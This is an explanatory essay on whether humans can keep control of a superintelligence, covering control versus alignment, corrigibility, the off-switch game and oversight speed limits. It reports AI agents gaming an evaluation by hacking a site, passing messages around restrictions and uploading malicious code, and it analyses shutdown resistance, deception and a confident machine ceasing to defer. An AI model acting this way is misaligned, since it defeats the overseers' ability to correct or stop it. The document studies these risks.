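# Will humans stay in control after superintelligence? How realistic the assumption is and what it does to safety plans

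## What human control of a superintelligence would mean

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many plans for making AI safe assume that once such systems exist, people will still be able to notice when one misbehaves, decide to correct it or switch it off, and carry out that decision. If people have lost the power to act, these plans fail. Planners therefore need some estimate of how likely humans are to stay in control, and some idea of what to do if they don't. Researchers disagree widely on both points. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because writers use the word "control" to mean different things.

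### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of them.

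Turing raised the obvious remedy, switching the machines off, in another BBC lecture of the same year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, first broadcast on 15 May. In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should still "feel greatly humbled". Turing's "even if" leaves open whether the off switch would work.

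I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "explosion" and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. For Good, the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

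Good's better-known statement came in the 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was hardly urging delay. The article also says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers keep returning to this sentence, and *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, begins with it. The proviso is odd because the instructions for controlling the machine are to come from the machine, so people must be able to trust it before they know how to control it. A fair number of current plans, in which AI helps to make the next AI safe, have the same structure.

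The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the difficulty its usual name, the "control problem", in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) explains that Bostrom treated it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf but may have interests of its own. Bostrom sorted the possible remedies into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Its makers might seal it off physically or cut its flow of information ("boxing"), run it on inferior hardware ("stunting"), or shut it down when it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals. Its makers might train it to keep within modest bounds, have it work out good values indirectly, or enhance a mind that is already benign, such as a human brain.

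### Alignment is a different thing from control

Bostrom counted both classes as forms of control. Later writers have tended to separate them, and most of what he put under motivation is now called alignment. An AI is aligned when its goals fit what its makers, or humanity at large, want, whether or not anyone can command it. Like a loyal adviser, an aligned AI might ignore a foolish order. An AI can also be under control without being aligned, as a resentful prisoner is in a secure cell.

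Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown even when it disagrees, falls somewhere between the two. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes it as both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, because a corrigible superintelligence would accept constraints it could overcome. If it accepts them because it values accepting them, somebody has already solved the alignment problem, at least for that value. The paper allows that a capable enough AI might instead reason its way to corrigibility because human trust helps it govern well among many other agents. That seems possible, but it is a less reassuring basis for a plan, since the reason would hold only as long as human trust remained useful to the AI.

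Solving alignment would not guarantee that humans stay in charge, so a planner who has grounds to believe the first still needs grounds to believe the second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw out their main abilities, have access to the main benefits, and have not lost control along the way. By superintelligent he means vastly better than any human expert wherever such superiority is possible (it isn't in noughts and crosses), but not necessarily the most powerful mind that physics allows. Carlsmith says that meeting this standard does not guarantee that the success will be permanent. For example, one developer could meet it while a less careful rival was about to cause a disaster.

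### Control of the system

The more familiar sense of control is about the machine. Control of the system is people's ability to understand, correct, limit, override and shut down an AI. The fullest short list of what this takes comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, requires five properties for "meaningful human control":

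- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it will not cross.
- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: they can stop it altogether.

Aguirre argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. The list is useful even to people who reject that argument, because it replaces a vague assurance with five things someone can check.

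Checking them takes some care, since a person can have the formal authority to do all five and be unable to do any. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on the management literature to define control as the capacity to initiate, constrain or terminate action. They distinguish it from oversight, by which they mostly mean reviewing what has happened and fixing it, or setting policy from a distance. A company that audits its AI's logs each month has oversight, but it has control only if it can prevent a bad action or stop it partway.

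The distinction also explains why a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what an automated system does, is weaker protection than it sounds. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, and the process is not designed to use that person's judgement.

A system can be under control without anyone approving each step. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a fuel injector pump, which works far too fast for human supervision but is still under control because its engineers understand it thoroughly and set its limits in advance. Setting limits in advance becomes impossible when a system's range of action is open-ended and its surroundings keep changing. A superintelligence put to general use would be an extreme case of this.

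### Control of outcomes

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, starting with people's goals and then considering the machine. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer who controls the fields but cannot cook will still go hungry after a good harvest. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not reliably win. The goals must also not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise. Applied to humanity, this definition gives control of outcomes, which is people's ability to set goals for their future and reliably reach them, whether or not they command the AI.

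Chin and colleagues name four things that anyone in control must have. One is the ability to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being worth having. By this definition, a population that received everything it had ever asked for but could no longer reset its goals would have lost control.

They also require a working control loop, in which the controller repeatedly senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and a government does it through statistics, ministers and laws. A government's loop can break at any stage. If the figures arrive two years late, faithfully carrying out orders will not help much. The decision-maker also needs a good model of its surroundings, including how its own actions will change them.

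The third requirement is called requisite variety, a term from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It means that a controller needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues add that only the capacity a system will actually use counts, so if a boiler's owners have set it never to run at full power, its capacity is the most power that setting allows.

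Finally, the parts of the system must have goals that fit together well enough. A delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers but gives them routes, rules and bonuses, and the parcels arrive because the drivers' aims roughly match the company's. This part of the framework matters most for superintelligence because it means people could, at least in principle, get what they want from agents they do not directly command.

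Control in this sense comes in degrees. It always belongs to someone specific and holds at some levels but not others, so the same change may give a government more control over its citizens and leave those citizens with less control over their lives. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which can no longer reliably serve their purpose even though no AI has replaced the judges.

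Under this broad definition, any failure to get what one wants through the fault of an AI is a loss of control. The paper acknowledges that such losses happen every day and cites an airline whose chatbot promised discounts against company policy. A planner worried about superintelligence needs more than this definition to pick out the losses that are both severe and hard to reverse.

### Losing one kind of control and keeping the other

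Suppose a city lets an AI run its power grid. The AI decides minute by minute which plants generate, which lines carry the load and, in a shortage, which districts lose power.

In the first case, the city's engineers have all five of Aguirre's properties. They can follow the AI's reasoning, change its targets, forbid it to cut off a hospital, reverse its decisions and switch it off. But the neighbouring cities have equally obedient AIs, all bidding for the same gas, and each winter the price rises further beyond what residents can pay. The council orders its AI to buy more cheaply, but it fails because the other AIs are following orders too. The city has complete control of its AI but has lost control of the outcome. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the region's subsystems are working against each other.

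The off switch doesn't help the engineers either. After ten years of automation, no one on the staff can balance the grid by hand, so switching off the AI would cut the city's power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. It is debatable whether such engineers still have Aguirre's fifth property, since the switch works but the consequences of using it would be unacceptable.

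In the reverse case, the AI has become too advanced for its operators to follow its decisions or alter its goals, and their override commands have no effect. But the city has kept batteries, local generators and people who know how to use them, so hospitals and homes still have power when the AI does something strange. The city no longer controls the AI, but it still controls its electricity supply, which is what it wanted the AI for.

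A more ambitious version of this second case is much more disputed. The city has no backup, but the AI cares about the residents. When they vote to close the coal plant by the river, the AI closes it, though nobody could have made it do so. Chin and colleagues' definition seems to count these residents as in control, because they set goals, revise them and get what they choose. A sceptic would say that they merely depend on the AI's generosity, since they could not enforce the next vote if it stopped caring. The dispute is about the word "reliably", and whether people can rely on goodwill that they can neither inspect nor compel. The residents seem to have control of outcomes only if they have strong independent reasons to expect the goodwill to last. A good record would be some evidence, but an AI that was waiting to act against them would have the same record.

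### Lost, lent or given away

Carlsmith gives the most careful account of losing control by force. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist shutdown, lie about its motives, tamper with its own training, escape from the computers that hold it, or help other AIs do these things. In a loss-of-control scenario, the extreme case, so many AIs go rogue, and humans and better-behaved AIs fail so badly to correct the problem, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately and together end up with all the power, even while they fight and trade with one another.

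Carlsmith deliberately doesn't count voluntary handovers of power to AI as loss of control, even if they leave humans with no power at all. This makes sense for studying how to stop AIs from going rogue, but a plan could fully meet Carlsmith's safety standard while humanity gave away its entire say over the future. A broader definition covers this case by saying that people lose control when they can no longer steer what happens to them, or can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Carlsmith does stress that voluntary handovers make a takeover easier, because an AI that already runs a laboratory's computer security or a country's police needs to seize much less.

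Voluntary transfers differ a great deal. Delegation means letting an AI decide while keeping a working power to take the decision back. The city is delegating control of the grid if it keeps a trained crew and has them run the network by hand for a day every few months. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists three human abilities that successful delegation needs: comprehension of the AI, instruction of it, and control. Control here means the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation when the other two have failed, most plainly by pulling the plug. This definition is narrower than Aguirre's, which includes comprehension, and it makes one difficulty easier to see. A person who doesn't understand a machine can still unplug it, but will have trouble knowing when to do so.

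A handoff is a deliberate transfer of most high-stakes decisions to AI, with no expectation of taking them back. People who worry about AI have long discussed the idea. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that "there must come a time when the last decision is made" and the programmers have no further special part to play. Yampolskiy wants an "undo" button for any such step and notes that some paths now under consideration lack one. Arguably, a handoff with a dependable undo button would just be delegation on a very large scale.

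Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future. It can happen by force, as in Carlsmith's scenario, or by drift, with no single decision that people could later identify as the turning point. For example, a city might leave its power grid to AI when the last human operators retire, then do the same with its water board, banks and ministries. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues that once AI systems make most decisions, humans no longer control the future. It also records the main objection, which is that people already own software that far outperforms them at many tasks and makes many "decisions", yet it has not disempowered them. This is a good objection to the claim that being outperformed is enough to lose control, but it is weaker against the worry about drift. People can easily stop using a chess program or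 a route planner, whereas the city cannot stop using its grid.

Four positions on superintelligence start from these distinctions. Some people think humans can keep control of systems far more capable than themselves if they limit what those systems may do and use other AI to help supervise them. Others think nobody could control a superintelligence and nobody should build one. A third group holds that AI could obey every order and still leave people without control of outcomes, so a plan must secure more than obedience, such as institutions that still answer to people or AI that cares about them. A fourth thinks humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, choosing the time and terms while it still can.

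## The case that humans can stay in control

People who think humans can keep control of far more capable AI usually say it depends on which decisions people reserve for themselves, how much access they give a system, and what sort of system they choose to build. They think the system's intelligence also affects the outcome, but much less than people tend to assume.

### Authority need not follow ability

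Hospital trustees and energy ministers direct people who know far more than they do, and the arrangement mostly works. The trustees cannot perform heart surgery, and few of the ministers could design the reactors they license. Their right to decide comes from ownership, law or election, so they keep it even though the people they direct are more capable.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, applies this to programming agents that outperform the engineers responsible for them. Even if an agent foresees the results of a choice more accurately than the engineers do, the choice may still belong to the project's owners, because they answer for its costs, risks and obligations. Gholinejad thinks the boundary of human authority should stay where it is as capability grows, while exercising that authority takes less effort. He labels this an opinion, and it concerns who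 ought to decide, so a sceptic could accept all of it and still doubt that people will be able to decide.

One practical obstacle is that a fast agent produces more work than people can read. Gholinejad models this with illustrative numbers. Each change to a program draws on five pieces of recorded knowledge about the project, and each piece has a 5% chance of being outdated, so about 23% of changes rely on outdated knowledge. Reviewers catch 80% of the affected changes they read. Suppose they can read 100 changes a day. If the agent makes 100, about 23 are affected and reviewers miss four or five. If it makes 1,000, about 226 are affected, and reviewers catch 18 and miss 208.

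Gholinejad proposes that people approve the project's few main decisions and rules, and that automatic checks compare every change with them. If the checks caught 90% of the suspect changes, about 23 would get through instead of 208. Gholinejad has not measured whether this works in practice, and a check that relies on an outdated rule will pass changes that follow that rule.

The comparison with human experts also has limits. Manheim and Homewood cite research on company boards which found that directors cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once, even when they supervise other humans. They add that overseers must understand a system well enough to notice when it fails. Instruments can help, as a speedometer helps a driver who would judge speed badly by eye, but someone would have to invent the equivalent for a superintelligence.

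Trustees can also ask a rival surgeon for a second opinion and rely on the courts to back them in a dispute, and a surgeon they dismiss cannot seize the hospital. The argument shows that a less able party can hold authority over a more able one, but it doesn't explain why the more able party would be unable to take that authority for itself.

### Power comes from access

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but propose preventing those capabilities from turning into power. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people would lose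 control only if growing capability turned into power and that power then worked against them. In their view, researchers who fear superintelligence have given up on blocking the first step and are trying to align systems that will be powerful anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose mostly old tools. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, as they now do in stock trading, and fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. Engineers can audit a system before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards and design its actions so that people can reverse them. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because either that person starts approving actions automatically or competitors who skip the step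 gain an advantage.

The AI that runs the city's power grid might plan the network better than any engineer, but under least privilege it could only submit a schedule and shift a few per cent of the load between lines. Separate hardware would refuse any other command, however well reasoned. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to critics, that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

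Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to grant access slowly, after a system has earned it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of testing could expand. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Carelessness can also hurt a company's business. They note that the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo in large part because Cruise lost its licence.

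This is probably the most practical case for human control, but it covers less than a planner might hope. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They count the tools people use as part of human intelligence, so in their view AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. They describe a world with very advanced AI, but about what comes afterwards they write, "We do not know." They also leave out military AI, and they concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. An essay written in response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs.

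A more immediate difficulty is that an AI can take access nobody gave it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Some other OpenAI agents passed messages through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. AI safety researchers have largely treated these incidents as a crisis for alignment, while a security engineer might ask why the agents could reach the internet at all. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between the two communities.

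The incidents don't refute the case for limiting access, since an agent with no route to the internet could not have hacked anything through it. But they show that limits on what an agent may access work only if somebody enforces them. The enforcement must also hold against the system it confines, and a superintelligence would presumably be better than its guards at finding flaws in software.

Slow adoption would not protect against an AI that had escaped its limits. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They are writing about human misuse, but the same would be true of such an AI. Their answer is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on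 a single chokepoint.

People may also give AI the access voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor see an "ever-present temptation" to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting errors to discourage people from doing so. That seems right for unreliable AI. But a system that almost never made visible mistakes would pass each test and receive more access afterward, so the discouragement would fade as the AI improved. Still, a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can supervise does not prove that people have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be, and that people who delegate keep real influence as long as they can replace the system or change the arrangement.

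### People choose what they build

Developers make a superintelligence over years and make many choices along the way, although discussions often start with a finished mind that humanity has to deal with. Developers decide what to train it on, whether it acts or only answers questions, and what it remembers from one task to the next. They can also run it thousands of times in invented situations and examine its internal workings, which no employer can do with an employee.

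Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these advantages when they discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop behaving well. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it as well as make it possible. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. A planner can accept this comparison and still want some protection while the research continues.

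However, developers can build a system without understanding it. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that the inner workings of neural networks, unlike those of nearly all other engineered systems, are incomprehensible. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings without producing separate parts that an engineer could inspect or replace. Erden concludes that such systems are inherently uncontrollable, apart from statistical guarantees about their behaviour. But he blames the current way of building AI and wants a different one, so his argument partly supports the idea that control is a design choice, though it also suggests that developers have so far chosen badly.

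### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes instead giving machines the aim of satisfying human preferences while leaving them uncertain about what those preferences are. The machine then has to learn from what people say and do. Somebody reaching for the off switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something they didn't want.

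Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell turned the idea into mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine picks the option with the highest expected value for the person, but it doesn't know for certain how much the person would value the action.

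Suppose the grid AI is considering whether to close a substation tonight for repairs. It puts a probability of 0.6 on the residents being glad, which would make the action worth +10. It puts a probability of 0.4 on their minding the blackout so much that the action would be worth -10. The options compare as follows:

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

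Waiting is the best option because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Whatever the probabilities, a person who always judges correctly replaces every negative outcome with zero, so waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The machine therefore has a reason to respect the switch without being programmed to.

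But people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 - 10e. If the person errs one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5. At e = 0.4 waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the machine does better by acting without asking.

### When the machine knows better

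The main objection follows from the same calculation. Let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, and suppose p is at least one half. Acting yields 20p - 10 and waiting yields 10p - 10e, so the machine defers only when e, the person's chance of being wrong, is less than 1 - p, the machine's own chance of being wrong.

| Machine's confidence (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which it stops deferring |
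|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

A superintelligence would presumably learn a great deal about what people want and become more confident in that knowledge. It would then have less reason to defer to people at the stage when they most needed the off switch to work.

One reply is that nothing has gone wrong in this case, because if the machine really is right 99 times in 100, people usually get what they want when it ignores them. That may be true, but people thought they were promised control of the system, and accepting this reply means giving that up and relying on control of outcomes instead.

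Defenders of Russell's approach can also argue that an AI's uncertainty about what humans want will not easily disappear. An AI might know everything about substations and still not know how residents would weigh a blackout against higher bills, partly because the residents haven't decided. What they want also changes, and they disagree with one another. This argument is fairly convincing for large and unfamiliar decisions but much less so for routine ones, and a superintelligence would make many routine decisions.

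The machine estimates p itself, and its estimate may be poor. If it is right only 90% of the time when it is 99% confident, a person who errs 5% of the time is worth waiting for, and a machine that took its own record into account would wait. But a machine that is badly mistaken about what people want may never consider the possibility that would correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) shows that such a machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers make errors in setting up its beliefs. So the argument for deference is weakest in the case the off switch is meant for, when the machine is confidently wrong.

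People could try to make fewer mistakes instead. If the machine is 95% confident, it will ignore a single reviewer who errs 10% of the time. But a majority vote of three such reviewers errs only about 2.8% of the time, so the machine would wait for them. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent, which they wouldn't be if all three relied on the same misleading briefing. Researchers are also testing whether AI assistants can help people judge work that is beyond them.

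The strongest reply seems to be to remove the machine's ability to act without asking, which the game assumes it has. If the substation's breakers respond only to a key that the engineers hold, the machine can't operate them without permission, whatever its opinion of the engineers. This combines Russell's approach with Narayanan and Kapoor's, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. The lock still works if the machine is overconfident, and a machine with some reason to defer is less likely to attack the lock. A designer could also train the machine to value accepting correction for its own sake, regardless of how the calculation comes out, though that means solving the problem of corrigibility.

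### Who is planning on control

AI companies have mostly committed to some form of human control, with varying degrees of confidence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability to help find a solution, but dissolved the team responsible the following year. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, promised to build AI that works within limits and rejected unbounded, highly autonomous systems.

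Anthropic addresses the deference problem in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, though Claude may object openly. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and could give a model mistaken values without the model detecting them, so the model's confidence may be misplaced. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called on the field to "pace the frontier", which Kapoor and Narayanan connect with a concern that safety efforts are falling behind AI's capabilities.

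Governments have made similar but vaguer commitments. At a White House summit in September 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

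The United States and China went further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, at least by the American account. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's wording is broader because it isn't limited to military decisions, and "control" is stronger than "involved".

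No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. During the interview, Bessent himself went from "any military decisions" to the narrower promise that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer would count as involved whether he had thirty seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI or the time and information to reject it, and neither government has said which it meant.

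## The case that a superintelligence cannot be controlled and should not be built

The promises the United States and China made in 2026 assume that people could keep very advanced AI under human control if they tried. Anthony Aguirre, who set out the five properties of meaningful human control, thinks they could not do so with a superintelligence, at least if developers build it the way they build AI now. His *Control Inversion* gives three reasons. An AI whose goals differed from people's would be an opponent they could not beat. Even an AI with the right goals would be too fast and complicated for them to direct. And competition would keep developers from taking the care needed to solve either problem.

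### An opponent people could not beat

Anyone who controls an AI must be able to overrule it. If its goals differ from theirs, overruling it sets back those goals, which gives it a reason to stop them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that the goals needn't be hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A sufficiently goal-directed system will therefore tend to seek resources and resist interference, which researchers call instrumental convergence. For example, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

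People would then be competing against something faster and better at strategy than they are. Aguirre expects them to lose, whatever constraints they imposed at the start.

The part of Aguirre's argument about constraints is open to doubt. People would design the constraints, and intelligence alone may not overcome them, just as skill at chess won't get a grandmaster out of a locked cellar. But a superintelligence is useful only if somebody reads its advice or runs its software, and both give it influence on the outside world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the view that letting such an AI send emails would be enough to give it vast power, because it would know what to say to get people to do what it wanted. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that manipulating a person isn't enough, since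 a decisive transfer of control still has to pass institutional and technical checks, but concedes that these checks would not stop an agent that got around them before anyone could respond. Nobody knows whether people can build checks that a superintelligence couldn't get around, so Aguirre's argument makes human defeat look likely but doesn't show that it is certain.

### The slow chief executive

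For an AI that instead shares its overseers' goals, Aguirre compares the overseers to a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her rapidly growing company. A year at the company passes in 7.3 days of her life. While she sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at the company. If she takes ten minutes to answer a question, the employee who asked it waits more than eight hours.

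The chief executive in the analogy could lose control of her company even if all her staff were loyal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive". In his telling, well-meaning staff develop ways to "route around" her so that the company can run in real time (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). They might first ask her to approve a general policy on small purchases, and later one on contracts. They would shorten their reports so that she could get through them, which means that they would choose what she read. She could have good reasons to agree to each change and still end up signing whatever they put in front of her.

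*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the same process using G, the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, and H, the rate at which a person can properly check them. If the chief executive works eight hours in every 24, she has just under ten minutes for each company day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, H is about one decision per company day. If her staff send her 20 per company day, she has 29 seconds for each. When G is far above H, according to the paper, approval is still formally required, but people base it on proxy signals, such as whether the paperwork looks complete.

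Fifty times human speed is a reasonable figure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as humans, although the physical world may slow it down.

| Speed of the company relative to its chief executive | Her time per company year | Company time during eight hours' sleep | Wait for a ten-minute answer |
|---|---|---|---|
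| 10 times | 36.5 days | 3.3 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 50 times | 7.3 days | 16.7 days | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 times | 3.7 days | 33.3 days | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Even the lowest figure would be hard to cope with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 still happened, but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. They would have had less time to understand each development and more pressure to act quickly, which the paper argues would have made a major mistake more likely.

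Speed is only part of the gap between people and a superintelligence. Given enough time, a slow chief executive could understand any memo her staff wrote, but Aguirre doubts that people could understand whatever a superintelligence wrote. He compared human control of a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors" in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025).

The analogy is weaker against people who rely on limited access and monitoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, rather than trying to approve everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds tested response procedures. Company boards work in roughly this way, setting rules, commissioning audits and keeping a veto over a few large decisions, such as selling the business. At fifty times human speed, a company year lasts 7.3 days, which is long enough for four eight-hour board meetings. People could therefore meet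 about as often as many real boards do, though the company would wait nearly 17 of its own days for each meeting to end. At a thousand times human speed, another figure Aguirre uses in the interview, a company year lasts less than nine hours, so the board could meet only once.

The analogy also treats the company's speed as fixed, but people own the computers an AI runs on and could run it more slowly. Aguirre has proposed something similar. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which condenses his earlier essay, calls for hard caps on the computation used to run AI, partly to stop it from operating too quickly.

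Like the hospital trustees, however, real boards have independent advice and courts to back them, which a superintelligence's overseers might lack. Boards can also undo most of what their staff do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that people have meaningful control over an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. If a company releases a program that copies itself across the internet, directors who learn of it at their next meeting are too late to stop it. The slow chief executive is therefore a strong argument against supervising a superintelligence by approving its decisions, but a weaker one against governing it through fixed limits, if those limits cover irreversible acts in advance and enforcing them doesn't depend on someone noticing in time.

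### Competition, and the way out that Aguirre leaves open

Fixed limits cost money, because a company whose AI stops for 17 days while the board meets will probably lose business to one whose AI keeps working. Aguirre's third argument is that competitive races and the economic pressure to delegate are likely to wear safeguards down. Aguirre adds that AI systems might spread on their own.

One recent event fits this prediction. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models had reached dangerous thresholds. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI could have reassigned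 the team's work, but the timing was still odd.

A government could remove much of the competitive pressure by imposing the same limits on every company at once, but nobody can do this at present. *Who Can Say No?* observes that different parties hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and that no structure connects them. So competition currently makes control unlikely, but not impossible.

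Aguirre doesn't quite say that controlling a superintelligence is impossible either. *Control Inversion* allows that people might reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always meets a written specification. Developers might start with a modest system and prove that it can't issue a command outside an approved list or alter the part that enforces the list. They would then make it slightly more capable and repeat the proofs before going further.

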